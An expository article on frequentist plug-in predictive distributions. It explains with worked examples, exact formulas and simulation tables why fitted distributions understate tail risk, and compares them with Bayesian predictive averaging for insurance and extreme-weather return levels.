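# Predictive distributions from frequentist point estimates, and why they understate uncertainty

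## What a predictive distribution is and how one estimate produces it

A predictive distribution is a probability distribution, based on the data in hand, for an outcome that nobody has observed yet, such as next year's strongest gust at an airfield or the survival of the next patient. It gives a probability for every range of outcomes rather than a single best guess, so an engineer or a doctor can see how likely the bad cases are.

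Forecasters almost never know the distribution that outcomes follow, so they have to infer it from a limited sample. Very often they fit one probability model to the sample and predict from it as though it were the true one. This is easy and works well with plenty of data, but with little data it understates the uncertainty. The understatement is largest, in relative terms, for rare extremes, which are often the reason for making the forecast.

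The *data-generating process* is the probability law that produces both the observed data and the future outcome. Nobody can inspect it directly, so statisticians start from a *model family*, a set of candidate laws that share one mathematical form and differ only in the values of a few numbers, the *parameters*. For example, the normal distributions are a family whose parameters are the mean and the variance. The statistician Ronald Fisher (1922) called the choice of form "specification" and treated it as a separate problem from estimating the parameters.

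A *point estimator* is a rule that turns data into a single value for each parameter. The most popular rule, *maximum likelihood*, selects the member of the family with the greatest *likelihood*, which is the probability (for continuous measurements, the probability density) that the observed data would have if that member were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) warns that the member that makes the data most probable need not be the most probable member given the data. Whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to members at all depends on how one interprets probability.

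### Frequentist and Bayesian probability

For a frequentist, a probability is a physical quantity, the frequency of an outcome in a long series of similar events or, on a related view, the tendency of a set-up to produce that outcome. A hypothesis is either true or false, so it has no such frequency, and a frequentist gives it no probability. For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, or a willingness to bet, so a hypothesis can have one. The Bayesian starts with a *prior* distribution over the parameters and uses the data to update it to a *posterior* distribution.

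Fisher's tea-taster example shows the difference between frequentist and Bayesian probability. A woman says she can tell whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she gets five cups out of five right. Someone guessing blindly would do that one time in 32. This is a frequentist probability because it is the probability of a result, assuming that a hypothesis is true. Suppose a Bayesian initially thought there was a one in three chance that she had a real skill, which would let her answer correctly three times in four. After the five cups, the Bayesian's probability that she has the skill is 243/307, or about four fifths. A strict frequentist accepts the arithmetic but denies that the result is the probability of anything.

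The two schools do not match the two readings exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some users of frequentist methods read the probabilities of events as degrees of belief. A participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue between a defender of each side, says that frequentist probabilities are those of drawing different samples, as opposed to probabilities of what is true given one sample. This is the useful contrast for prediction, where it means that a frequentist treats a forecasting rule as a procedure and asks how it would perform across all the samples that might have been drawn, while a Bayesian asks what to believe about the next outcome given the sample that was drawn.

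### From ten waiting times to a forecast

Suppose someone has timed ten waits, which average 5 minutes, and wants a distribution for the next one.

The forecaster starts by choosing a family of distributions. The exponential family is a natural first try for waits because it describes events that arrive at random and at a steady average rate. It has one parameter, the mean μ, and the chance of waiting longer than y minutes is e^(−y/μ). The forecaster then estimates μ from the ten waits, which add up to 50 minutes. The likelihood of μ is μ^(−10) · e^(−50/μ), which peaks at the sample mean, μ = 5. Substituting 5 for μ gives e^(−y/5) as the chance of a wait longer than y minutes.

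All that remains is to read off whatever anyone wants to know. The chance of waiting more than ten minutes is e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. Half of all waits should be shorter than 5 ln 2, about 3.5 minutes. The 99% point, the length that only one wait in a hundred should exceed, solves e^(−y/5) = 0.01, which gives y = 5 ln 100, or about 23.0 minutes. (Values like these last two, below which a stated share of outcomes should fall, are *quantiles*.)

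Substituting the estimate selects one member of the family, and the forecaster then treats μ = 5 as if it were known to be the true mean. But the likelihood of μ = 4 is 76 per cent of the peak value and that of μ = 6 is 86 per cent, so the ten waits are only weak evidence against either. The 99% point would be 18.4 minutes with a mean of 4 and 27.6 minutes with a mean of 6. The forecast does not account for this spread or for the sample size, so ten thousand waits averaging 5 minutes would give the same 99% point of 23.0 minutes.

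The substitution produces the *plug-in distribution*. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2021) lists "naive" and "estimative" as other names for the method. In *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts*, Jewson (2025) prefers "point estimate prediction" and estimates that many hundreds of scientific papers have used it, including recent assessments of extreme winds in Europe, wildfires in Canada and dam overtopping.

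Predicting from a single point estimate is the prevailing practice in medicine, according to *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026). The typical model is a logistic regression, an equation that turns a patient's characteristics into the probability of, say, a heart attack. The modeller publishes one set of coefficients, which gives each patient one probability. Sadatsafavi and Riley describe this as collapsing everything in the likelihood function to a single point.

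Other estimation methods can replace maximum likelihood. The method of moments picks the member of the family whose mean (and variance, if there is a second parameter) matches that of the sample, and for the exponential family it gives the same estimate of 5 minutes. The methods of L-moments and probability-weighted moments instead match averages that weight each observation according to its rank by size. Researchers often use probability-weighted moments to fit the generalised extreme value distribution, a family for quantities such as the largest rainfall of each year. Medical modellers often penalise the likelihood, which pulls the coefficients towards zero and makes the predictions less extreme.

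These rules can select different members from the same data. For the normal family, the usual moment estimate of the variance is a little larger than the maximum likelihood estimate, and Jewson found that it produced slightly better calibrated forecasts. The forecasts were still far from well calibrated, which he explained by noting that the moment estimate is also a point estimate. Even when a better estimator selects a better member, the forecaster still predicts from that member alone.

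### The Bayesian average

A Bayesian does not have to select a member at all. Write x for the data, y for the future outcome, θ for the parameters, θ̂(x) for the estimate and π(θ | x) for the posterior distribution. When the data and the outcome are independent once θ is fixed, the two predictive distributions are:

Plug-in: p(y | θ̂(x))

Bayesian: ∫ p(y | θ) π(θ | x) dθ

In *Admissible predictive density estimation*, Brown, George and Xu (2008) compare two ways to form a predictive distribution for normal data. The first substitutes an estimate for the parameter. The second averages all members of the family, weighted by their posterior probability. The second method is much older. Tian and colleagues trace it to a 1774 memoir in which Laplace derived the predictive distribution for a count of successes.

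The averaging is easier to see in a simplified version of the waiting-time example, where the mean can only be 4, 5 or 6 minutes and each value is equally probable before seeing the data. The likelihoods then give posterior probabilities of 29, 38 and 33 per cent. The chance of a wait longer than 23.0 minutes is 0.3 per cent if the mean is 4, 1 per cent if it is 5, and 2.2 per cent if it is 6. The average of these chances, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is about 1.2 per cent, compared with the plug-in figure of 1 per cent. The average is higher because a mean of 6 raises the chance of such a long wait more than a mean of 4 lowers it.

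Suppose we have n − 1 observations from a normal distribution with known variance 1. The plug-in predictive distribution is normal with the estimated mean and variance 1. The Bayesian one, with a flat prior, has the same mean but variance 1 + 1/(n − 1), which is 1.1 after ten observations. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026) gives this example and notes that only the Bayesian distribution accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate.

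The formulas produce different kinds of distribution. Tian and colleagues stress that the Bayesian predictive distribution is always a conditional distribution. It is what the forecaster's own probabilities imply about y once x is known. The plug-in distribution is an estimate of the distribution that y follows, and is not conditional in that sense. Another sample would have given a different estimate. A frequentist has to interpret "99 per cent" in terms of how the whole procedure behaves.

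In *Predictive Distributions in Statistics*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) admits that the Bayesian approach to prediction is "vastly more straightforward than a frequentist one". The forecaster uses one rule to go from prior to posterior to prediction, accounting for uncertainty throughout. Shalizi does not adopt this approach because its simplicity depends on reading the prior as the forecaster's real initial uncertainty about θ, a story he calls an "origin-myth" and does not believe. That leaves him with more complicated frequentist methods, of which the plug-in is the simplest.

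### Why the procedure is reasonable

Shalizi also defends the plug-in up to a point. The argument assumes that the family contains the true process, so some parameter value θ* gives exactly the right distribution for y. It further assumes that the estimator is *consistent*, meaning that θ̂ approaches θ* as the sample grows, and that a small change in θ makes only a small change in the distribution. The plug-in distribution then approaches the true one.

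The average of n exponential waiting times with true mean μ has a standard deviation of μ/√n, which is 32 per cent of μ for ten waits and about 3 per cent for a thousand. The fitted 99% point is the fitted mean multiplied by ln 100, so it approaches its true value at the same rate.

This argument fails if no member of the family is true. The Bayesian predictive distribution also needs the right family to converge on the truth, and it needs the updating to be consistent. Shalizi remarks that the Bayesian agent is always convinced of its own consistency and can be mistaken. The two approaches are therefore in much the same position in the long run. The disagreement is about what to do when the sample is small and a different ten waits would have given a different forecast.

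A plug-in model for medical use also has practical advantages, since it fits on one line of a paper and anybody can apply it and get the same answer. A Bayesian model computed in the standard way is in effect a large collection of simulated parameter values, which is harder to publish and to move from one hospital to another. Sadatsafavi and Riley, who favour a Bayesian method, suggest that this difficulty may discourage health researchers from using Bayesian models.

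### Scores, coverage and calibration

A *scoring rule* compares predictive distributions by giving each a numerical penalty that depends on the distribution and on the outcome that then occurs. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster who knows the true distribution cannot get a lower average penalty by reporting a different one (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

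The standard example is the logarithmic score, which assigns a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the density at the outcome. Under the fitted waiting-time distribution, the penalty is 2.6 for a wait of 5 minutes and 7.6 for a wait of 30 minutes. Maximum likelihood selects the member of the family with the lowest average log score on the observed data. That is a good reason to favor it, although the score is calculated on the same data used to fit the distribution.

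The expected extra penalty for predicting with one distribution when another is true is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the true mean wait is 6 minutes and the forecaster uses 5, the divergence is only 0.018 per forecast. But the forecaster puts the chance of a wait beyond 23.0 minutes at 1 per cent, when it is actually 2.2 per cent. An average score can therefore look good even when the forecast is badly wrong about the tail, so anyone who cares about extremes needs to check them directly.

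*Coverage* provides such a check. A predictive distribution gives each event a *nominal* probability, here 1 per cent for a wait beyond the fitted 99% point. Coverage is the share of times the next wait would fall inside its predicted range if the whole exercise were repeated many times. Each repetition uses ten new waits to compute a new estimate and a new 99% point, and then observes one more wait. Both the data and the outcome vary between repetitions, so coverage accounts for the randomness of the sample, which the plug-in formula leaves out. Forecasts have *calibration*, also called reliability, when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur.

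Tian and colleagues report that under fairly general conditions the coverage error of the plug-in method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it vanishes as the sample grows. With only ten waits, the error is still noticeable. When Jewson simulated this case, an exponential family with ten observations, the next value exceeded the fitted 99% point about 2.3 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 1 per cent.

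## Why the fitted distribution is too narrow

Jewson estimated the 2.3 per cent figure by simulation, but for the exponential and normal families a few lines of algebra give the exact figure and show where the excess comes from. The derivations below assume that the family contains the true process, so the forecaster's only error is in the parameter values.

### Normal outcomes with a known variance

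Suppose the outcomes are normal, and the forecaster knows their variance σ² but not their mean μ. The estimate of μ is the average ȳ of n observations, so the plug-in distribution is normal with mean ȳ and variance σ². That variance is correct, since the next observation z really does scatter around μ with variance σ². The trouble is that the forecaster has centred the distribution on ȳ, so what matters is how far z falls from ȳ:

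z − ȳ = (z − μ) − (ȳ − μ)

The two terms on the right are independent, because z played no part in the average. The first has variance σ² and the second has variance σ²/n. Variances of independent quantities add, so the prediction error has variance

σ² (1 + 1/n)

The plug-in distribution leaves out the 1/n term, so after ten observations its standard deviation is about 5% too small. The nominal 95% interval, ȳ ± 1.96σ, then contains the next observation 93.8% of the time.

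The plug-in is exactly as wide as the true distribution, which is the normal distribution someone who knew μ would use. It is too narrow for someone who has only ȳ, because their prediction must also allow for error in the centre.

The error z − ȳ is a *pivot*, meaning that its distribution does not depend on the unknown parameter μ. In *Prediction and asymptotics*, Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox (1996) use this pivot, which they credit to Fisher (1935), to obtain a normal predictive distribution with mean ȳ and variance σ²(1 + 1/n). This is the same as the flat-prior Bayesian distribution described earlier, but the derivation uses no prior.

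### Normal outcomes with an unknown variance

The forecaster usually has to estimate σ² as well. The maximum likelihood estimate, σ̂², is the average squared deviation of the observations from ȳ. Its expected value is (n − 1)/n times σ², which is too small, because ȳ lies closer to the sample's values than μ does. The usual correction is to divide the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, which gives an unbiased estimate, s².

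To find the coverage, divide the prediction error by its estimated standard deviation:

t = (z − ȳ) / (s √(1 + 1/n))

This ratio would be standard normal if σ replaced s. But s² is σ² multiplied by a random factor that is independent of the numerator and has a known distribution (chi-squared, divided by n − 1). The unknown σ therefore cancels, and the ratio is again a pivot. It follows *Student's t distribution* with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal but has heavier tails. The tails are heavier because s is small when the observations happen to lie close together, and a small s makes the ratio large.

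In *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010) apply this to maximum likelihood forecasts. The nominal 95% interval is ȳ ± 1.96σ̂, and z falls inside it when t lies between ±1.96 √((n − 1)/(n + 1)). For ten observations, these limits are ±1.77. A t variable with nine degrees of freedom falls within them with probability 89.0%, so the interval misses about one outcome in nine instead of the nominal one in twenty.

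Replacing σ̂ with s removes the bias in the variance, but it raises the coverage only to 90.6 per cent. Multiplying s by √(1 + 1/n), to allow for the error in the mean, brings it to 91.8. The coverage is still 3.2 points below the nominal 95 per cent because s varies from sample to sample. Although s² equals σ² on average, underestimating σ lowers the coverage more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. An interval with the right centre covers 88.3 per cent of outcomes if s is 20 per cent too small, which is 6.7 points below the nominal level, and 98.1 per cent if s is 20 per cent too large, which is only 3.1 points above it.

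### Exponential waiting times

For waiting times with true mean μ, let a be the nominal probability of exceeding the fitted point and write L = ln(1/a), which is 4.6 for a = 0.01. The fitted point is then μ̂L, where μ̂ is the average of the n observed waits. Given μ̂, the true chance that the next wait is longer is

e^(−L μ̂/μ)

This is a only if μ̂ happens to equal μ. To get the chance over repeated samples, average it over the possible values of μ̂. The ratio μ̂/μ is the average of n independent exponential variables with mean 1, so the expression is a product of n independent factors. Each factor has the form e^(−(L/n)E), with E exponential with mean 1, and has the average value 1/(1 + L/n). Hence

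true exceedance probability = (1 + ln(1/a)/n)^(−n)

The formula does not depend on the unknown μ. For a = 0.01 it gives 2.26 per cent with ten waits, 1.22 per cent with fifty and 1.11 per cent with a hundred. For a = 0.001 and ten waits it gives 0.52 per cent, more than five times the nominal probability.

Johnston (2025), in *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails*, points out that the plug-in quantile μ̂L is unbiased in this example, so its average over repeated samples equals μL, the true 99% point. With ten waits, the fitted point falls below the true one in only 54 per cent of samples. Even so, the next wait exceeds the fitted point more than twice as often as it should.

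Johnston proves that this happens with any distribution whose density falls steadily as the outcome grows, not just the exponential. If an estimated quantile is unbiased but varies at all from sample to sample, the outcome exceeds it too often, because lowering the threshold by some amount adds more probability above it than raising it by the same amount removes.

Gerrard and Tsanakas interpret the excess as additional insolvencies among insurers. European solvency rules require insurers to hold enough capital that the chance of insolvency within a year is at most 0.5 per cent. Suppose many insurers each fit a normal distribution to ten past losses by maximum likelihood and hold capital equal to its 99.5 per cent point. Some will hold too much and some too little, and none can tell which from its own data. Across all of them, the regulator should expect 2.24 per cent to fail within a year,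 or about one in 45, whereas the rules allow at most one in 200.

### Why the relative error grows into the tail

An error of 30 per cent in the estimated mean is typical with ten waits. If the estimate is 30 per cent too low, the true chance of exceeding the fitted 99% point is 0.01^0.7, or 4.0 per cent. If it is 30 per cent too high, the chance is 0.01^1.3, or 0.25 per cent. The average of the two is 2.1 per cent, above the nominal 1 per cent, because the low estimate raises the chance by three percentage points, while a high estimate can lower it by at most one, to zero.

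The imbalance is worse further into the tail. At the 99.9% point, the same two errors give 0.79 and 0.013 per cent, which average four times the nominal 0.1. At the median they give 61.6 and 40.6 per cent, which average 51.1, close to the nominal 50, so a forecaster who checked only the middle of the distribution would miss the problem.

Expanding the exact formula shows how fast the problem grows. When L² is small compared with n, the true exceedance probability is roughly

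a (1 + L²/(2n))

The relative error therefore grows with the square of ln(1/a). To keep it to about 10 per cent, a forecaster needs roughly 110 waits for the 99% point, 240 for the 99.9% point and 430 for the 99.99% point. Johnston's rule of thumb for high quantiles is at least 250 observations. For a fixed sample size, the ratio grows without limit as a shrinks. With ten waits, an event with a nominal probability of one in 10,000 happens almost fifteen times as often as predicted.

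The next table gives the true exceedance probabilities, in per cent, of points fitted by maximum likelihood. Gerrard and Tsanakas calculated every row except the first, which follows from the variance formula for the normal distribution.

| Family and unknown parameters | Nominal 1%, n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | Nominal 0.1%, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean unknown | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.16 |
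| Normal, variance unknown | 2.12 | 1.53 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.57 |
| Exponential | 2.26 | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Normal, both unknown | 3.23 | 1.97 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.04 |

Not knowing the variance does much more harm than not knowing the mean, because an error in the scale shifts each fitted quantile in proportion to its distance from the centre, while an error in the mean shifts them all by the same amount. The exponential distribution's only parameter sets its scale, and the figures for it are close to those for the normal with unknown variance.

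Gerrard and Tsanakas show that heavy-tailed families need not do worse. If x is exponential, e^x follows a Pareto distribution, a standard model for very large insurance claims. Fitting the Pareto to the transformed data gives the transformed quantile, and the next transformed value exceeds it exactly when the next original value exceeds the original quantile. The exponential row of the table therefore also holds for the one-parameter Pareto, and the last row also holds for the lognormal. The number of unknown parameters matters more than the heaviness of the tail. So does the quality of the estimator, as Gerrard and Tsanakas found when they had to simulate the Weibull family.

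### The general size of the error

The same reasoning works for families with no exact formula. Tian and colleagues set it out for a single parameter θ. Let κ(θ̂) be the true probability that the outcome falls below the fitted point when the estimate is θ̂. If θ̂ equals θ, this is the nominal probability. For estimates near θ, approximate κ by a parabola and average over repeated samples. Most estimators have a bias of about b/n and a variance of about v/n, so

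coverage ≈ nominal + [b κ′(θ) + ½ v κ″(θ)] / n

This is why the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, or is *of order 1/n*. Tian and colleagues cite Cox (1975) and Beran (1990) for the result, which holds under *regularity conditions*. These mainly require the family to be smooth and the estimator to be well behaved.

For the exponential, b is zero, v is μ² and κ″ is −aL²/μ². The formula then gives a shortfall of aL²/(2n), the same term as in the expansion above. With ten waits and a = 0.01, the approximate shortfall is 1.06 percentage points and the exact shortfall is 1.26, so the approximation is usable even for a small sample.

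The formula also gives a general explanation of why an unbiased estimator does not solve the problem. Such an estimator makes b zero but leaves the term with v, which arises because κ is curved and estimates vary. More data reduce that term, but no choice of estimator can make v zero.

The formula does not require the coverage error to be negative. The fitted exponential is almost exactly right at its lower end, where the next wait falls below the fitted 1% point very nearly 1% of the time. Smith (1997), in *Predictive Inference, Rare Events and Hierarchical Models*, reports Cox's observation that plug-in prediction intervals typically cover too little. In all the examples here, coverage is too low in the tails that people usually care about.

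The order-1/n result extends to dependent data. *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) finds an error of the same order for plug-in intervals whose coverage is conditional on the most recent observations. But the regularity conditions exclude some practical cases. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) describes a counting problem in which the coverage error persists no matter how large the sample is.

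### Fixed thresholds behave differently

So far, the forecaster has used the data to set the threshold. If someone else has fixed the threshold and the forecaster only estimates the chance of exceeding it, the bias can go the other way. *Parameter uncertainty in exponential family tail estimation* studies such estimates, which insurers use to price reinsurance, and finds a significant upward bias in the tail.

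If the threshold for a waiting time is the true 99% point, the true probability of exceeding it is 1 per cent. Over many samples of ten waits, the plug-in estimate of that probability averages about 1.5 per cent. Samples with a large mean dominate this average because they can raise the estimate by several percentage points, while the others can lower it by at most one. When forecasters instead set thresholds from their own fitted distributions, samples with a small mean dominate the average rate at which outcomes exceed those thresholds. The same fitted distributions therefore overstate, on average, the risk of exceeding a fixed threshold and understate how often outcomes exceed thresholds set from the data.

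Smith uses the exponential distribution to show that this affects the comparison with Bayesian methods. He measures the squared difference between the estimated and true probabilities of exceeding a fixed value. His Bayesian forecast averages over parameter values using the Jeffreys prior, a default prior computed from the distribution family, and gives a higher tail probability than the plug-in does. In large samples, the Bayesian estimate is more accurate when the true probability is above about 0.18, and the plug-in is more accurate below that. Smith calls the result disturbing because he is interested in rare events. He also argues that coverage is too narrow a standard for judging predictive methods.

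I don't think this justifies using the plug-in to set reserves or design flood defences, where what matters is how often outcomes will exceed a level computed from the data. Squared error is also a lenient measure for small probabilities, since an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-thousand event has a squared error of only one in a million.

### Aitchison's comparison of whole distributions

Coverage checks one point or interval at a time. In 1975 the statistician John Aitchison compared whole distributions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, averaged over repeated samples. This average is the *risk* of a forecasting method. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) describes the plug-in as the conventional choice before Aitchison's paper. Aitchison showed that for normal data with known variance,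 the wider normal distribution has a lower risk than the plug-in for every true mean.

A formula in Kuboki (1993), in *Inferential Distributions for Non-Bayesian Predictive Fit*, makes this easy to check. Let the true variance be 1 and let the forecaster predict with a normal distribution that has mean ȳ and variance 1 + w. The risk is

½ [ ln(1 + w) + (1 + 1/n)/(1 + w) − 1 ]

The logarithm is the penalty for spreading the probability more thinly. The fraction penalises outcomes far from the centre, and it falls as w grows. The plug-in has w = 0 and a risk of 1/(2n). The risk is lowest at w = 1/n, where it is ½ ln(1 + 1/n). With ten observations, the plug-in's risk is 0.0500 and the minimum is 0.0477. The widening need not be exact, since any positive w up to about 0.21 gives a lower risk than the plug-in. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) also obtains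 improvements simply by expanding the variance.

Aitchison also treated the gamma family, which includes the exponential, though Kuboki corrected one of Aitchison's formulas. For ten exponential waits, the plug-in distribution has a risk of 0.060, compared with 0.049 for the Bayesian predictive distribution with the Jeffreys prior. For any number of waits n above one, the plug-in's risk is higher by exactly 1/(n(n − 1)).

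A general theorem underlies these examples. *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models* (Fushiki, 2005) also attributes it to Aitchison. If the parameters are drawn from a prior and the forecaster uses that same prior, no predictive distribution has a lower average risk than the Bayesian one. This is because, under these assumptions, the Bayesian predictive distribution is the correct distribution of the next outcome given the data. The log score is proper, so reporting any other distribution raises the expected penalty.

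In the normal and exponential results, the Bayesian distribution has lower risk than the fitted one at every value of the parameter, so the comparison doesn't depend on averaging over a prior. Where a result does depend on that averaging, a frequentist can fairly object that nobody has reason to believe the prior.

### Komaki's result

In 1996 Fumiyasu Komaki explained the improvement geometrically, treating probability distributions as points in a space and the model family as a curved surface within it. A point estimator always selects a point on the surface. Averaging several nearby members of the family generally gives a point off the surface, just as the midpoint of a straight line between two places on a globe lies inside the globe. For example, a mixture of normal distributions with variance 1 and different means has a variance above 1, so it cannot belong to the family of normal distributions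 with variance 1.

Komaki proved that the forecaster can usually improve on the fitted member by moving off the model surface. His result covers every *asymptotically efficient* estimator (one that is as precise as possible in large samples), so switching to another estimator of that kind does not make the move unnecessary. Corcuera and Giummolè (1999), in *On the relationship between α-connections and the asymptotic properties of predictive distributions*, extend the theorem to other measures of divergence and show that the best move is at right angles to the surface, with a size proportional to 1/n. For the normal with unknown mean, this move leads to a normal with variance 1/(1 − 1/n), which agrees with Aitchison's 1 + 1/n except for terms of order 1/n².

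There is no such gain if the family has zero "mean mixture curvature", as *Asymptotic Properties of Bayesian Predictive Densities* (2015) calls it. The simplest case is a single coin toss. Averaging a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time with one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time gives another coin, so every average is still in the family.

Whether a predictive distribution lies outside the family also depends on how the forecaster defines the family. *Predictive densities for multivariate normal models based on extended models* (2022) lets the variance of the forecast vary even though the true variance is known. In this larger family, the Bayesian predictive distribution with a flat prior is a plug-in distribution with a suitably larger variance.

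### The order of the gain

The improvement in Kullback–Leibler risk is small. Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities*, writes the risk for large samples as

A/n + B/n² + …

The coefficient A is half the number of parameters, both for the maximum likelihood plug-in and for the Bayesian predictive distribution under any smooth, positive prior. The methods differ only in B, so the gain appears at order 1/n². In the normal example, the gain is about 1/(4n²) for each unknown mean, which is about a twentieth of the risk with ten observations and about a two-hundredth with a hundred.

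Widening the fitted distribution removes a coverage error of order 1/n, but reduces the Kullback–Leibler risk only by order 1/n². The plug-in variance is too small by a fraction of about 1/n, and the divergence grows with the square of that fraction because it is flat near its minimum. Most of the risk comes from error in the estimated centre, which widening cannot correct.

The case for widening also depends on the direction of the divergence. The usual version averages over outcomes from the true process, so it heavily penalises a forecast for treating outcomes that occur as nearly impossible. The reverse version averages over outcomes from the forecast, so outcomes that the forecast leaves out hardly count. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* notes that under the reverse version the Bayesian solution is itself a plug-in distribution, and Corcuera and Giummolè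 find no need to go outside the model for what they call full exponential families, such as the normal and the exponential. But real outcomes come from the true process, so the usual version corresponds to the log score a forecaster will receive.

George and colleagues report that, for predicting three or more normal quantities at once, Komaki (2001) found a Bayesian predictive distribution with lower risk than the wider normal at every value of the means. Its prior pulls the forecast towards a chosen point, and the gain is largest when the true means lie near that point. For a single quantity, no method has lower risk than the wider normal at some means without having higher risk at others.

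## Measuring the error by simulation, with extreme weather as the example

The exact figures in the previous section cover the normal distribution, the exponential distribution and the families that can be transformed into one of these. Most families, including the ones climate scientists usually fit to extreme weather, have no exact formula for the error, so researchers measure it by simulation.

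Forecasts of extreme weather usually take the form of return levels. The *return level* for T years is the value that a year's maximum exceeds with probability 1/T, and T is its *return period*. The 200-year temperature at a weather station is therefore the 99.5% quantile of the distribution of its annual maxima. A plug-in return level is the same quantile of the fitted distribution.

The standard choice for annual maxima is the generalised extreme value (GEV) family. It has a location parameter μ, a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter ξ, and the probability that the year's maximum stays below x is

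exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter ξ determines the tail. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and a negative ξ gives a distribution with an upper limit. When ξ = 0, the distribution is the Gumbel, whose tail is close to exponential.

For many underlying distributions, the maximum of a long run of independent values has approximately a GEV distribution, and the approximation improves as the run gets longer. This result from extreme value theory is the reason for using the GEV family. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, stress that extreme value models remain approximations at any sample size. In the simulations below, the researchers exclude this approximation error by drawing the data from the same family that they then fit, so they measure only the error from not knowing the parameters.

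### The test, step by step

Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, use a test that they adapted from Gerrard and Tsanakas:

1. Choose a family, a sample size n and true values for the parameters.
2. Draw a large number of training sets from the true distribution, each with n values.
3. Fit the family to each training set and compute the level that the next outcome should exceed with the nominal probability α.
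4. Substitute each predicted level into the true distribution to get the probability that the next outcome really exceeds it.
5. Average these probabilities over all the training sets and compare the average with α.

If q̂ is the level predicted from one training set and F is the true distribution function, step 4 computes 1 − F(q̂). Jewson and colleagues call the average in step 5 the *predictive coverage probability* and its difference from α the *reliability bias*.

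In the earlier waiting-time example, the true mean is 5 minutes and each training set contains ten waits. A training set that averages 4 minutes gives a fitted 99% point of 18.4 minutes, which the next wait exceeds with probability e^(−18.4/5), or 2.5 per cent. If the training set averages 6 minutes, the fitted point is 27.6 minutes and the probability is 0.4 per cent. Over many training sets, the probabilities average 2.26 per cent, matching the exact formula.

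In a more literal version of the test, step 4 instead draws a new random outcome for each training set and counts how many outcomes exceed their predicted levels. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* gives both versions as programs of about ten lines each in the statistical language R. Both converge to the same answer, but counting is slower because it adds the randomness of the outcome to that of the training set. In the waiting-time example, it needs about 23 times as many repetitions to reach the same precision.

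The researcher uses the true parameters to draw the training sets and to score the forecasts, but fits the family to the training data alone. Step 4 is impossible with real data because nobody knows F. The test therefore evaluates a forecasting method, and we can't use it to determine whether a particular forecast is too high or too low.

### When the true parameters affect the answer

The researcher has to choose true parameters for the simulation. For many families of distributions, this choice does not affect the measured error, so the result holds even though the forecaster does not know the real parameters.

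Each normal observation in a training set can be written as μ + σz, where z is standard normal. The fitted mean and standard deviation shift and scale with the data, so the fitted quantile is q̂ = μ + σq̂₀, where q̂₀ is the quantile fitted to the z values alone. The next outcome is μ + σz′, and it exceeds q̂ exactly when z′ exceeds q̂₀. Neither z′ nor q̂₀ depends on μ or σ, so one simulation with mean 0 and variance 1 is enough to estimate the probability of exceeding the fitted quantile for every normal distribution. For the same reason, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change how often the temperature exceeds the forecast level.

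The same argument works for any family whose only parameters are a location and a scale, such as the Gumbel, the logistic and the Cauchy. Taking logarithms extends it to the log-normal and the Weibull. The exponential has only a scale parameter, which is why the unknown mean dropped out of its exact formula. Jewson calls all these families *homogeneous*.

The argument fails for distributions with a free shape parameter, such as the GEV, the gamma and the generalised Pareto (the usual family for the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold). No change of units turns a GEV distribution with shape −0.25 into one with shape 0.25, so the researcher has to repeat the simulation for several shapes. The forecaster then has to use the result for the shape nearest to the estimate, which may be some way from the true shape.

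Someone without the original data can still correct a published forecast by replacing its nominal probability with the simulated one. If the forecast uses a homogeneous family and that family is right, the corrected forecast is exactly calibrated. For the GEV, the same correction is only approximate.

### Fifty years of annual maxima

Jewson and colleagues applied the test to 12 families with 50 values in each training set, a fairly typical length for a record of annual maxima. They drew 5,000 training sets for each family and repeated the test three times to check that the results were stable. In all 12 families, outcomes too often exceeded the high return levels estimated by maximum likelihood. The next table gives the true return periods, in years, for the normal distribution and a GEV with shape −0.25.

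| Nominal return period | Normal | GEV, shape −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 36 |
| 100 | 74 | 59 |
| 150 | 106 | 76 |
| 200 | 135 | 89 |

A 200-year level from the fitted normal therefore has an actual return period of 135 years, and one from the fitted GEV has an actual return period of 89 years. An engineer who fits a GEV to 50 annual values and wants protection against a true 100-year event would have to build for a nominal return period of more than 200 years.

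In the normal column, the simulated exceedance probability at the 100-year level is 1.35 per cent, which matches the exact figure that Gerrard and Tsanakas obtained from the t distribution. No exact figure exists for the GEV, but a larger error is to be expected because the family has a third parameter, the shape, which controls the tail. Only a handful of the 50 values lie far enough out to give much information about the shape, and an error in the shape has more effect the further the forecaster extrapolates.

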